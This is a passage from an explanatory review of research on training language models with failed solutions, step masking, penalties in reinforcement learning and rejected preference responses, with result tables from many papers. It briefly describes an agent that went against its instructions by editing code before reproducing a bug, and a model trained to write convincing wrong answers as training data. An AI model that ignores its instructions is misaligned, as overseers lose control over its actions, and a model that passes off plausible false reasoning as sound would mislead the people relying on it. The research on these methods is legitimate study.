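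Gemini gave the same label to only 23% of the failed MMLU solutions and attributed 47% to faulty logic. These failures were more often genuine, and they produced a much smaller benefit. The two sets also differ in subject, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

Mistaken rejections cannot fully explain the result, because they could make the incorrect half as useful as the correct half but not more useful. The two halves may have differed in other ways. Tian and colleagues removed the longest solutions, and equalised the number of examples so that the halves would "differ only in correctness". They do not describe matching the halves by question, difficulty, or the length of the remaining solutions. Questions that a teacher gets wrong are usually harder. Wrong solutions tend to be longer, as Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, so the incorrect half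 may have contained more text to learn from.

Answer format may also explain some of the gap. MMLU-Pro, one of the general reasoning tests, offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should earn at least 10%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.47% before training, although it scored 66% on the easier MMLU. It probably wasn't giving its answers in a format the scoring program could read. Gains on such a test partly measure whether a student has learned to format its answers correctly. For four of the five students, the incorrect half had its largest lead on MMLU-Pro, up to 21 points.

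Another result fits this explanation. For four of the five students, "incorrect" mathematics raised the general reasoning average more than correct solutions to MMLU questions did. Failed mathematics seems unlikely to teach more about law or biology than correct answers in those subjects, but it could more easily teach a student to work through a question and finish with a readable answer. Perhaps the incorrect half contained a wider range of answer formats, because a mathematics checker is more likely to misread unusual ones. Counting the unreadable answers from each student would test this.

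### Three proposed causes

Tian and colleagues attribute the benefit to diversity, slower fitting and higher entropy.

The paper argues that correct solutions follow a few similar patterns, whereas failures go wrong in many ways. It borrows an idea from invariant risk minimisation, a theory about training one model in several environments. If each type of error is a separate environment, the model should come to rely on reasoning that works in all of them. But 71% of the failed mathematics solutions fall under one label, and that label describes how the solutions were marked. The MMLU failures are spread more evenly across the types of error, so the theory would predict a larger benefit from them, but their benefit was smaller.

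The argument about slower fitting starts from the training loss, which falls more gradually on incorrect solutions. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the student is learning general reasoning instead of shortcuts that work only on the training problems. If shortcuts were the problem, a student trained on correct mathematics should get worse at other subjects as training went on. The scores of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro show no such decline:

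| Passes through the data | Correct only | Incorrect only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| 5 | 30.3 | 44.0 |
| 10 | 32.5 | 52.1 |
| 15 | 32.2 | 52.2 |
| 20 | 32.7 | 53.7 |

Overfitting late in training explains little of the difference, because the gap was already 14 points at the first checkpoint. The student trained on correct solutions lost three points on MMLU after the tenth pass, but the final gap on that test was 12 points.

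A student model can learn more from solutions that are harder to fit, even when every solution is correct. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave about 500,000 mathematics problems to two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and kept only solutions with the right answer. Students fitted the DeepSeek-R1 solutions more closely, with a final loss of 0.2 to 0.3 against about 0.6 for the gpt-oss-120b solutions. On five mathematics tests, however, the students of gpt-oss-120b scored higher on average, by about 5 points for Qwen models and 21 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Longer training did not close the gap. These results support a link between slow fitting and better generalisation, but they also show that the link can appear without failed solutions.

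Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is choosing between two equally likely tokens. While reasoning, the student trained on incorrect mathematics had about 36% higher entropy than the student trained on correct mathematics, and it wrote "maybe", "wait" and "but" more often. Students trained on incorrect solutions also had a higher pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, on out-of-domain tests for k from 4 to 32.

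Tian and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about two dog walkers, in which x cannot be zero. The student trained on correct solutions answered zero anyway. The other student first got 3, found that it was wrong, tried another reading of the problem and reached the right answer, 5.

But more exploration is not always better. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often jumps to a new idea without following the last one through, and that student models trained on its solutions picked up the habit and got stuck on side paths. Removing the solutions that branched most often from the training data raised the students' scores by an average of 3.6 points, even though it left fewer correct examples to learn from. All the tests were in mathematics, so a tendency to explore might still help with unfamiliar subjects. Higher entropy could also be just a side effect of training on harder or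 less consistent text.

### Giving more weight to stubborn examples

Tian and colleagues turned the idea about slow fitting into a training method, gain-based loss weighting (GLOW), which uses correct and incorrect solutions together. It does not take into account which are which. After each pass through the data, it measures how far the loss on each example has fallen since the previous pass. If this improvement is Δ, the example's weight is

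w = α[1 − σ(βΔ)]

where σ is the same squeezing function as in the DPO loss, and α and β are settings that the developer chooses. With α = 1 and β = 12, an example whose loss has not changed gets a weight of 0.50. If its loss has fallen by 0.1, the weight is 0.23, and if it has fallen by 0.2, the weight is 0.08. Training thus concentrates on whatever the student is not yet picking up. Early on, when the student was Qwen2.5-3B, up to 80% of the most heavily weighted examples were incorrect solutions. The proportion later drifted towards half.

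Trained with GLOW on the mixed mathematics data, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.18 in mathematics, 67.25 in general reasoning, and 55.85 in planning and medicine, all higher than the corresponding averages in the earlier table. The benefit remained after further training with RL on school mathematics, when the model that began with GLOW scored 76.47 on MMLU, compared with 72.82 for the one that began with ordinary SFT and received the same RL.

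These tests all mixed correct and incorrect solutions, so they don't show whether GLOW would work as well on correct ones alone. GLOW would also give more weight to a hard-to-learn solution whether it contained an unfamiliar but valid argument or made no sense.

### Right and wrong answers to the same questions

Yang and colleagues took 19,000 correct and 19,000 incorrect solutions to the same questions from a public collection of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Using the same questions for both sets removed one of the main uncertainties in this kind of comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on each set separately, again by plain SFT, and tested the resulting models on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. The model trained on correct solutions scored 52.75% on the 2024 problems and 39.42% on the 2025 problems, while the model trained on incorrect solutions scored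 41.67% and 34.00%.

Training on the incorrect solutions gave worse results, by 11 and 5 points, but still far better than no training. Yang and colleagues report scores of 10.00% and 13.33% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. That is not quite the right baseline, because they say they started from the base version of the model, which lacks the additional training that makes it follow instructions.

These findings are compatible with those of Tian and colleagues, who also found a small advantage for correct solutions within mathematics. This experiment by Yang and colleagues did not cover other subjects, where the surprising result appeared.

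The pattern is similar in software repair. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records of AI agents trying to fix bugs in programs. They kept 5,000 attempts that passed the tests and 5,000 that failed. The table compares the three experiments, using the two Qwen2.5-14B students and the 2024 AIME problems. The last column shows a student's improvement from failed attempts as a share of its improvement from successful ones.

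| Experiment | Before | Failed attempts only | Successful attempts only | Share of improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics average (Tian and colleagues) | 39.3 | 63.8 | 68.2 | 85% |
| AIME 2024 (Yang and colleagues) | 10.0 | 41.7 | 52.8 | 74% |
| Software repair (Slinko and colleagues) | 7.0 | 28.5 | 30.9 | 90% |

JetBrains Research's blog post *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* suggests that a student model learns both how a capable teacher reasons and uses its tools, and which actions lead to success. The teacher's failed attempts can still teach the first, which seems to account for most of the improvement.

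Adding failures to a good set of successes does not always help. When Slinko and colleagues trained the student on all 10,000 attempts, it resolved 28.5% of the test tasks, fewer than it did after training on the 5,000 successes alone. When Tian and colleagues added the incorrect half, the average mathematics score fell slightly for all four Qwen students but rose for Llama.

### Separating good steps from bad

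One way to limit the harm is to label each attempt, as in the earlier example of the "wordy" and "tight" sentences. Negative-aware training, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this with a prefix that marks whether a trajectory succeeded.

This method's weakness is that one label covers a whole attempt. If a failed attempt contains 20 steps and only five are bad, the other 15 also appear under the "failed" prefix. The model can still benefit from those good steps, but it learns to associate them with failure.

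Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, which Slinko and colleagues developed at the software company JetBrains, works on individual steps. They began with a public collection of about 25,000 software repair attempts, 61% of which had failed the final tests. Each attempt consists of dozens of steps, such as opening a file, running a command or changing code. The team examined 20 attempts by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps in failed attempts were mistakes.

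Their procedure has three stages:

1. A second language model, the critic, reads a failed attempt and labels each step as good, unnecessary or harmful. It does not see whether the attempt passed the tests.
2. The developer gives harmful steps a weight of zero and all other steps a weight of one.
3. The student trains by SFT on the full record, with each step's loss multiplied by its weight.

Masking keeps a harmful step in the text that the student reads but doesn't train the student to produce it. In an example from JetBrains Research, the agent went against its instructions at step 4 by starting to change code before it had reproduced the fault. Masking removes step 4 from the loss, but the student still sees it when learning to predict steps 5 to 9. If the agent later repairs the damage, the student learns the repair without learning the mistake.

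The student model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The critic was Claude Sonnet 4, which cost $660 for 5,000 attempts. The table gives results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with pass@7 in the last column.

| Training data | Tasks resolved | Resolved at least once in seven tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.0% | not given |
| Failed attempts | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| Failed attempts, masked | 29.7% | 43.2% |
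| Successful and failed attempts | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Successful attempts | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Successful attempts and masked failed attempts | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Successful and failed attempts, both masked | 29.4% | 41.2% |

The 27.7% that JetBrains Research reports for unmasked failed attempts is the lowest of three training runs, so it makes masking look more effective than the average would. The table shows the average instead. In this fairer comparison, masking gained about 1.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.8).

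Adding masked failures to the successful attempts gained 1.3 points, or about six more repairs out of 500. Repeated tests put the confidence interval at 0.4 to 2.3 points. But two models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average, and Slinko and colleagues report repeated training runs only for the failed attempts, so the gain could be partly luck. The student trained on both kinds of attempt also had twice as many to learn from as the student trained on successes alone. The original collection contained nearly 10,000 successful attempts, almost enough to train a student on 10,000 successes for comparison. That would have shown whether failures are worth using when more successes are available.

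On 444 hand-labelled steps, the critic caught only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. The student therefore still imitated most of the mistakes. A better critic might help more, but one that flags too many steps would remove useful examples.

False alarms may also explain why masking the successful attempts too lowered the result from 32.2% to 29.4%. Successful attempts contain fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the critic's warnings there could have been wrong.

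A more reliable signal can make masking useful even for good demonstrations. *SWE-Lego* (2026) uses terminal error messages to find invalid commands and incorrect arguments, then masks the agent responses that caused them. It doesn't mask responses that cause errors by running tests or reproducing a fault, since those errors are often part of the job. This improved the model by more than 2 points. The method misses bad ideas that produce no error message, but it rarely masks good ones.

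*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar step with 6,548 successful attempts by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The developers masked every turn in which the model had formatted a command incorrectly. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 11% to about 20%, but this increase combines the effects of masking and of training on successful attempts.

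### Learning to recover

Masking can teach recovery only if the agent recovered. In a failed attempt, the agent may have corrected some small errors, but it usually didn't correct the error that made the attempt fail.

Tian and colleagues reproduce a solution from their training set that shows the problem. Qwen3-8B was asked to find a car's average speed from a graph of distance against time. The labels on the vertical axis (0, 40, 80, 120 and 160 miles) appeared at every second unit, so each unit stood for 20 miles. The model read the labels correctly but treated each unit as 40 miles. The rest of its method was sound. It divided the total distance by five hours and got 64 miles per hour, twice the right answer. It then checked the distance in two ways, used the wrong scale both times, and concluded that the answer was correct.

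A student model that imitates this solution gets useful practice in reading a graph of total distance and calculating an average speed, but it also practises checking its work without finding the mistake.

The obvious remedy is to add the missing correction. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (2024), Ye and colleagues pretrained models on artificial school mathematics problems, some with solutions that contained a wrong step followed immediately by its correction. These models reasoned more accurately than models pretrained on the same amount of error-free data. Supplying a correct repair each time was easy for the artificial problems, but it is much harder for real software or advanced mathematics.

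STeP, a later method for training agents (Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses a stronger model to correct errors. As Slinko and colleagues describe it, this teacher model checks for errors and follows each one with a reflection and a correction. The developer then masks the error, so the student model is trained only on the response to it. This takes more work than labelling old failures because the teacher has to take part during the attempt. It is also a weaker test of discarded material, since the most useful part of the record is new.

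A model that imitates failed attempts can learn the valid steps in them, and sometimes how to recover from a mistake. The evidence is mixed on whether it also learns to vary its own attempts in useful ways. Tian and colleagues found that student models trained on failed attempts solved more out-of-domain problems when allowed several tries. In software repair, however, models allowed seven tries solved 42.3% of tasks after training on failures and 45.8% after training on successes.

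Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a student model to reproduce its examples, including their mistakes. Slinko and colleagues estimated that imitating the mistakes lowered performance by about a point, but their critic missed most of the harmful steps, so the full effect may be larger. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions even picked up its tendency to abandon ideas too early, although all of those solutions ended with the right answer.

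## Experiments that penalise failed attempts

Training can also make a model less likely to repeat a failed attempt, either by penalising the attempt or by comparing it with a better one. A penalty doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so it should help mainly when the model's other options are good. The experimental results mostly fit this expectation. Penalties alone can improve a capable model about as much as rewards do, but they achieve almost nothing on problems the model can hardly ever solve.

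### Learning from failures alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition questions. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a checker marked them. One copy learned only from the correct answers, which training made more likely. Another learned only from the incorrect ones, which training made less likely. Other copies used both. The team then gave each copy 256 tries at every test problem:

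| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

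On a single try, the model scored about the same whether it had learned from failures or successes. Training on failures gave a slightly better score on MATH, while training on successes gave slightly better scores on the other two tests. The gap was much wider at 256 tries, where the copy trained on successes did worse than the untrained model on all three tests.

A model can have a high pass@256 and a low pass@1. On a test with two problems, for example, a model that solves each of them once in twenty tries has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@256 of practically 100%, while a model that always solves the first and never the second scores 50% on both measures. Rewarding a correct answer moves a model towards the second pattern, because it makes that answer more likely and all others less likely, including correct answers reached by another route. Entropy fell quickly in the copy trained on successes,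 but stayed close to its original level in the copy trained on failures.

The results are stronger evidence that penalties preserve variety than that they extend what a model can solve. On MATH, the copy trained on failures matched but did not beat the untrained model at 256 tries. On AIME 2025, it solved only two more of the 30 problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even blind guessing would get about 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 tries.

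The method in the last row of the table, which gives successes one-tenth weight, is probably the most useful in practice. The model trained this way did about as well as any other copy on a single try and kept most of its variety. It also avoided the decline that Zhu and colleagues saw after hundreds of steps of training with penalties alone.

### Recovered ability or new knowledge

Qwen3-4B, the second model in the experiment, can reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly (non-thinking mode). Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in non-thinking mode. After training with penalties alone, it reached a pass@1 of 94.0 on MATH, compared with 94.5 for the original model in thinking mode.

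The model could therefore already solve nearly all of these problems when given the right prompt. The penalties seem to have made that ability available in the other mode, which is a smaller achievement than teaching new mathematics. Training only on successes did not do this, and it made the model's pass@k on MATH significantly worse.

Answer length may explain the difference. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained only on successes wrote shorter and shorter answers, while one trained only on failures wrote longer ones. When a model is trained in its non-thinking mode, rewarding correct answers could entrench its brief style, and penalising incorrect ones could push it towards the longer reasoning it could already produce.

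The scores can't rule out new knowledge, since a model at 94% has little room to improve. A better test would use problems that Qwen3-4B fails even in its thinking mode.

### Other models and unfamiliar tasks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on mathematics and, separately, on logic puzzles. The table gives some of the scores:

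| Model and test | Before | Failures only | Successes only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, mathematics (MATH500) | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Llama, mathematics (MATH500) | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama, "Operation" puzzles (KOR-Bench) | 60.4 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen, logic puzzles (SynLogic) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, logic puzzles (SynLogic) | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

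In the first three rows, successes alone did about as well as failures alone. On SynLogic, where both models started near zero, only successes helped, and they helped a lot. The mathematics of penalties would predict this, because probability taken from one wrong answer would mostly go to other wrong answers, while a rare success gives the model a correct answer to learn from.

Wu and colleagues conclude that penalties alone work only where a model is already strong. Llama's mathematics results don't quite fit this conclusion. They class Llama as weak in mathematics, yet penalties alone raised its score by 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for successes alone. Perhaps a model only needs to solve a fair share of the problems for penalties alone to work, and Llama did so here.

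The methods also differ, as Zhu and colleagues gave every failure the same penalty, while Wu and colleagues used the settings of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. If Wu and colleagues kept DAPO's group-based scoring for the failures-only runs, a puzzle on which every attempt failed would usually have contributed nothing to training. The comparison with successes would still be fair, but the experiment would be a weaker test of penalties alone on very hard problems.

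Some of Qwen's existing ability may come from memorised questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for Llama. But memorisation can't explain all the gains from penalties, because they also improved Llama on the Operation puzzles, none of which it could complete word for word.

Tang and colleagues tested three models, all based on Qwen, and got a different result for each:

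- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either half of the answers, but less than with both. At 32 tries, penalties alone were only about as good as ordinary training, which weakens the claim that they give the greatest variety.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's answers, got worse with either half and improved only with both.
- Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress on failures alone and eventually produced garbled characters. On successes alone, it began guessing answers without reasoning, and its score dropped sharply before recovering.

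Tang and colleagues got the best results on held-out questions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B when they gave successes half the weight of failures. Zhu and colleagues gave successes a tenth of the weight of failures, so the best balance is uncertain, but both teams found it useful to give failures more weight.

### How much the checker matters

Wu and colleagues also trained models with both rewards and penalties after replacing the checker's marks with random ones or ones that rewarded wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B gained 16.7 points on MATH500 with random marks and 16.2 with rewards for wrong answers, both more than half of the 30.2 points it gained with correct marks. Llama lost about six points in both cases.

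A Qwen model's improvement in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from the marks. A useful control for Zhu and colleagues' experiment would penalise the same number of answers at random. If that raised the score by nearly as much, the content of the failures would explain little of the improvement.

On SynLogic, Qwen scored 42.6 when its training answers were marked correctly, 10.2 when they were marked at random and zero when training rewarded wrong answers. An unreliable checker therefore does the most harm on unfamiliar tasks, where developers have the most to gain from training.

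### Finding the step that went wrong

A simple penalty applies to every token of a failed answer, even if only one step is wrong. Working out which step caused the failure is called credit assignment. In 2024, Setlur, Garg and colleagues proposed a solution in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*.

A question about fruit illustrates the problem. Four apples and three pears cost $25, seven apples and six pears cost $49, and the student has to find the price of an apple. If x is the price of an apple and y the price of a pear, doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives x = $1. Adding the two equations instead gives 11x + 9y = 74, which is true but not much help, and writing "y = 5" next is wrong.

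The method values a step by having the model continue from that point several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Suppose that 60% of continuations succeed before the model adds the equations, 40% succeed afterwards, and none succeed after "y = 5". (These percentages are invented.) Adding the equations lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points, and "y = 5" lowers it by another 40. Setlur and colleagues use the term "first pit" for the first step from which continuations generally fail, which here is "y = 5".

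In one experiment, researchers cut each failed answer off after its first wrong step, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to prefer a correct solution. This avoids penalising the model for later steps, which may be sound reasoning from a false premise.

The experiments used DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B, with up to 128,000 problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The baseline was SFT on these solutions. Adding the per-step comparison improved the models as much as using eight times as many problems and solutions. Further SFT on the model's own correct answers helped only as much as doubling the data, so training on failures had a benefit that training on more correct answers did not provide.

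Extra data reduced errors slowly. Setlur and colleagues estimate that the error rate is proportional to D^−0.15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the amount of data. By those estimates, eight times the data cuts the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The method also has to generate many continuations to locate each fault.

Penalising failed attempts helped only when the method located the fault. When Setlur and colleagues paired whole correct answers with whole incorrect ones, DPO did not improve on SFT, even after they adjusted β. The benefit also depended on the starting model. In an artificial path-finding task, the per-step method helped a model early in its training but not one that had already memorised the training examples, because the memorised pattern produced right answers during the continuations and so received credit.

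Later methods save computation by using information from inside the model instead of generating continuations. Early in training, Tang and colleagues' method gives extra weight to high-probability tokens in failed answers and low-probability tokens in successful ones. Average scores on five tests were 3.3 to 4.6 points higher than with DAPO. But high probability doesn't reliably identify the tokens that caused a failure, since the model also assigns high probability to ordinary grammar. The method probably helps mainly by keeping the model's answers varied.

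*ResRL* (2026) comes closer to locating the fault in a failed answer. It compares the model's internal representation of each token in that answer with the representations typical of correct answers, and bases the strength of the penalty on the part that doesn't match. This should protect reasoning that right and wrong answers share. In mathematics, *ResRL* reports improvements of 9.4% in average accuracy and 7.0% in pass@128 over uniform penalties.

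### Failures that look right

A model learns little from an answer that breaks off halfway, because such an answer is easy to tell from a good one. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* describes a way to generate failed answers that are harder to recognise as failures.

The researchers first trained a reward model to distinguish correct mathematical answers from incorrect ones. They then used RL to train a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give wrong answers. It received the highest reward when its response was correctly formatted, its final answer was wrong, and its reasoning scored well with both the reward model and another language model acting as judge. Correct answers received little reward, and badly formatted responses received a penalty, which stopped the model from failing in trivial ways.

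Ordinary failures mostly contained faulty logic, while the manufactured ones more often relied on a false fact or a misstated theorem in an otherwise orderly argument.

The researchers used these answers as the rejected half of DPO pairs, with the target model's own correct answers as the chosen half. The target models had already been through RL. Their average scores on seven tests were:

| Model | RL only | With ordinary failures | With plausible failures |
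| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

These averages differ from the published ones because the paper divides the sum of seven scores by eight. The paper also reports an average improvement of 2.03% for Qwen2.5-7B, but its individual scores give an improvement of only 0.5 points, or 1.2% in relative terms. Even this smaller improvement depends on large gains in two tests, while scores on three others fell.

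Penalising plausible failures produced scores 0.9 to 5 points higher than penalising ordinary ones, but barely higher than stopping after RL. Penalising ordinary failures made all three models worse. Similarly, training on whole-answer pairs did not help in Setlur and colleagues' experiments.

Penalising correct answers can make a model worse. In one variation, the researchers no longer required the manufactured answers to be wrong, so the rejected half could include correct solutions. They started from Qwen2.5-7B without the earlier RL, and its average on five mathematics tests fell from 33.3 to 27.0. Training with answers that had to be wrong raised it to 34.5. Ordinary checkers also reject many correct answers, so a developer who penalises everything its checker rejects risks similar damage.

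Another model wrote the plausible failures, so they were off-policy. Training on off-policy failures is less risky with DPO than with a bare penalty, because DPO's push weakens as the gap between the two responses grows. The experiment doesn't show whether a model learns more from its own mistakes, because the two sets of failures also differed in how convincing they were.

### When almost every attempt fails

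Some problems are so hard that a model may never produce a success to learn from. *Learning from failure to tackle extremely hard problems* (Lee and Fanti, 2025) gives the example of drug design, where very few candidate molecules work and each test requires a laboratory. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing when all its attempts fail, and penalties alone eventually ruin the model.

Lee, Amos and Fanti (2025), in *BaNEL*, propose a method that uses failures without directly penalising them:

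1. The model makes a batch of attempts, all of which fail.
2. A second model learns to imitate those failures, often over many passes.
3. The first model proposes new attempts. For each one, the program divides its probability under the first model by its probability under the failure model, and keeps the attempts with the highest ratios.
4. The checker tests only the attempts that remain. If they all fail, the first model learns to imitate them, the second model learns from them as well, and the cycle repeats.

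Suppose the first model gives two attempts the same probability, 0.001, and the failure model gives them 0.004 and 0.0002. Dividing the first model's probability by the failure model's gives ratios of 0.25 and 5, so the program keeps the second attempt. The first model therefore imitates failed attempts, but only those least like its earlier failures.

Lee and colleagues also tried using one model for both jobs, with a prompt such as "generate an incorrect answer" for the failures. This also changed how the model behaved without the prompt, so they kept the two models separate.

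They tested the method on three tasks and removed every success from the training data. In the first, a model that had learned to draw only the digit 0 had to draw a 6. In the second, a model had to write addition sums that another model would get wrong. The table gives average success rates over five runs. The comparison method is random network distillation, which rewards a model for trying unfamiliar things.

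| Task | Before | BaNEL | Random network distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawing a 6 | 8 × 10⁻²⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻²³ |
| Finding sums that cause errors | 0.04% | 11.1% | 0.08% |

The third task used six school mathematics questions that a small Qwen model almost always got wrong. BaNEL did better than its rival on four and worse on one. On the remaining question, it matched its rival with about one-sixth as many checks.

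In the addition task, BaNEL found that the other model made mistakes when a number began with zeros, as in "006509+602096=", although its training data contained no such numbers. It also found mistakes in sums that involve carrying digits. Lee and colleagues then wrote a simple program to generate sums of each type, and at least 99% of them caused an error.

This task suits the method unusually well. A failed attempt was usually an ordinary sum that the other model answered correctly, so writing sums unlike past failures meant writing strange ones, which was close to the goal. The method suits proofs less well, because an attempted proof can be unlike all previous failures and still be wrong.

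The tasks also leave out the cases where the method would be most valuable. The addition task allowed 7,500 checked attempts. At the original success rate of 0.04%, plain sampling should produce about three successes, which a developer could train on. Drawing a 6 was far beyond plain sampling, but even after a 13,500-fold improvement, one success would still take about 10²¹ attempts. A more convincing test would be a task on which plain sampling finds nothing and BaNEL finds a success within the allowed number of attempts.

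BaNEL's success rate also rises and then falls during training, and the table reports the best results. A developer who has never seen a success cannot measure that rate, so they have no reliable way to know when to stop training.

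## Experiments on the rejected half of preference pairs

Unlike a penalty alone, a preference pair gives the model a better response to move towards. But a developer who already has good responses could train on those alone, so it isn't obvious what the rejected ones add. Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. Geng and colleagues concluded that the difference in quality between two responses can improve a model even when both are weak. Most of their results are compatible, although the conclusions sound opposed.

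### Changing one response at a time

Pan and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had gone through SFT but not preference training. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of questions with answers from several language models, and used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into tiers from best to worst. In one set of DPO runs, they always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. In another, they always rejected the worst response and varied the chosen one.

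The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed rival. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, corrected for length because AI judges tend to favour long answers. Four other tests, on mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and truthfulness, need no judge. The table gives the average score on these four tests and the difference between the average reward scores of the chosen and rejected responses.

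| Chosen | Rejected | Reward gap | AlpacaEval 2 | Four other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | | | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 68.3 |

Moving the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, while moving the rejected response from high to worst raised it by 2.9. The rejected response's reward score changed more (5.3 points against 4.0), so per point of reward, changing the chosen response raised the AlpacaEval score about five times as much.

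Pan and colleagues report that the quality of the rejected responses had no consistent effect. On UltraFeedback, though, the AlpacaEval score rose slightly each time the rejected responses got worse. Scores on Open Assistant 2, a smaller collection of 4,603 prompts, showed no such trend and stayed between 19.2 and 20.9.

The four other tests gave different results. On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen responses raised the average across these tests by 2.9 points, and making the rejected responses worse raised it by nearly as much, 2.2 points. Pairing high responses with the worst ones even gave a better average (70.4) than pairing the best responses with high ones (69.1). The Open Assistant 2 results don't confirm this, since worse rejected responses added only 0.3 points there, compared with 2.4 for better chosen ones.

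When the rejected response stays the same, improving the chosen one also widens the gap between them. To separate these effects, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 reward points raised the AlpacaEval score by only 0.8 points, and widening it from 1.9 to 3.5 raised it by 1.4. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly the same raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. This is their best evidence that the chosen response matters more, at least on AlpacaEval.

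*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) offers weaker support. The team, which includes two of the same researchers, started from the same model and replaced the chosen responses with the highest-scoring of several samples. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons with one trained on the original pairs. A second round of replacement and training raised this to 58.6%, but that round also started from the improved model.

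### What the rejected responses added

On AlpacaEval, SFT on the chosen responses alone did nearly as well as DPO, as one might expect if the chosen response matters so much. SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses scored 35.8, and DPO with the worst responses as the rejected half scored 36.5. Online DPO, which uses the model's current outputs as the rejected responses and in theory behaves almost like SFT, scored 37.6.

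On the four other tests, however, SFT averaged 68.1 and DPO with the worst responses averaged 71.2. The largest difference was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods (57.1 for SFT and 62.2 for DPO). On Open Assistant 2, the average was about one point higher with DPO. Pan and colleagues used different learning rates for the two methods, which could explain some of these differences. Still, the model seems to have learned something from the responses a reward model had judged bad that it did not learn by imitating the good ones, and this largely did not show up in the AlpacaEval results.

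### Learning from two weak answers

Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback to keep only responses from models that rank below Llama 3.2 3B in public comparisons, then used them to train the stronger Llama 3.1 8B. In a second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the chosen responses itself and Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected ones, so no chosen response was beyond the ability of the model being trained. The scores are averages over eight tests.

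| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
| --- | --- |
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on the weak chosen responses | 56.1 |
| DPO, weak responses over weaker ones | 64.5 |
| SFT on its own responses | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own responses over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's responses over its own | 63.2 |

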